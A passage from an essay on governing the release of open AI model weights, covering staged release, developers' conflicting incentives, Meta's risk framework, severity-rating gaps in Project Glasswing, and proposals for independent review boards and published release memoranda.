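Z.AI's early stages fit the matrix, but its last stage may not. The matrix's middle column recommends staged or controlled release, without specifying when the stages should end. If the ratings were the same in the final stage as in the first, the matrix would give no reason to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues don't report what the partners found, what anyone fixed, or whether the model had moved from the yellow zone to the green one. Finishing an evaluation doesn't in itself reduce the risk,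 so a developer could complete every stage on schedule and still publish a model as dangerous as it was at the start.

Project Glasswing's figures are embarrassing, but outsiders can at least see how many patches are missing. Z.AI's reported conditions for publishing GLM-5.3 did not include any specific defence, so outsiders have nothing comparable to check.

### Who rates the model, and what they gain

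In all three cases the developer decided how dangerous its own model was. Commey describes a developer's interest with a simple formula:

Developer's payoff = profit from the release − (share of the harm it bears × total harm)

Suppose publishing a model's weights would earn a developer $200 million by attracting customers to its other services, and would do $1 billion of expected harm to other people. If the developer bears 5% of that harm, publishing is worth $150 million to it:

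$200 million − (0.05 × $1 billion) = $150 million

Society loses unless the public gains more than $800 million in other ways. A developer can also benefit from an open release by making its model a technical standard or undercutting a competitor's product. A company that sells access to a closed model has an incentive to keep it closed.

Developers also face pressure from rivals. In the essay accompanying Meta's August announcement, Mark Zuckerberg presented open models as critical to challenging the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune. A rival's release can be a good reason to change a rating, but it also changes what the developer stands to earn. When a company lowers its rating after such a release, outsiders can't easily tell whether it had a sound reason or was acting out of commercial interest.

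Meta's framework does little to separate these interests. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and the officer supervises the director and approves deployment. The officer also promotes Meta's models. The Next Web quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, calling Muse Spark 1.3 competitive with Fable 5.1. Employees can report violations anonymously, but the reports go to both executives and an internal governance team. Meta's board provides some further oversight.

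Severity ratings in Project Glasswing varied considerably with the rater. By May, outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that severity for only 62.4%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in Anthropic's public record of disclosed flaws. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the software's maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Maintainers have reasons to play down flaws, and Garrity's employer sells competing information about vulnerabilities. Still, the model's ratings were higher in both comparisons, and the first comparison comes from Anthropic. These are ratings of software flaws rather than models, but they give reason not to rely on one interested party's scale.

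### Review boards and published memoranda

One remedy is an independent board that rates the model or approves the release. The board would need access to the altered versions of the model and the unpublished test results, and the power to stop a release. Outside testers can't replace such a board, since Inkling's four testers each examined only one area and Thinking Machines then made the release decision.

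A board has weaknesses too. It would depend on the developer for much of its information, and a dispute could arise over who chose the speakers, as happened with the bird flu board. Its members might become too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but probably never notice a delayed treatment. A board also has no authority over developers that don't submit to it. If it blocks one company's model and a rival publishes an equivalent a month later, the block protects the public for a month at most. That is a reason to give the same board authority over several developers, which would probably require a law.

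The other remedy is to publish the reasoning. Commey proposes a release memorandum that states the period it covers and lists the groups affected. It would estimate each group's chance of getting the capability with and without the release, and give evidence on how the capability would lead to harm or protection. Meta's risk reports come fairly close to this. They include test results, safeguards and the reasons for the decision, and Meta promises to explain any omissions when it can do so safely.

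Publication lets outsiders find problems. Because Anthropic published its detailed record, Garrity could see that it listed only 202 patched flaws, compared with 421 in the company's headline count. Some of the gap may be due to slow updates, since Anthropic had updated the record in bulk only twice.

Some details would be dangerous to publish straight away. For these, Anthropic includes hash commitments in its record of flaws. These are short digital fingerprints of documents that stay secret for now. When the company later publishes a document, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. A developer could do the same with its full ratings, so it couldn't quietly rewrite them after an accident.

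A memorandum can't stop a bad release, however, and Meta promises only to publish its reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". That may be good enough for a hosted model, but a memorandum on open weights has to come out before the upload, early enough for outsiders to object. A board's approval is also most valuable before the upload. If developers will accept outside review of only a few decisions, they should accept it for decisions to publish the weights of models that rated high before safeguards.
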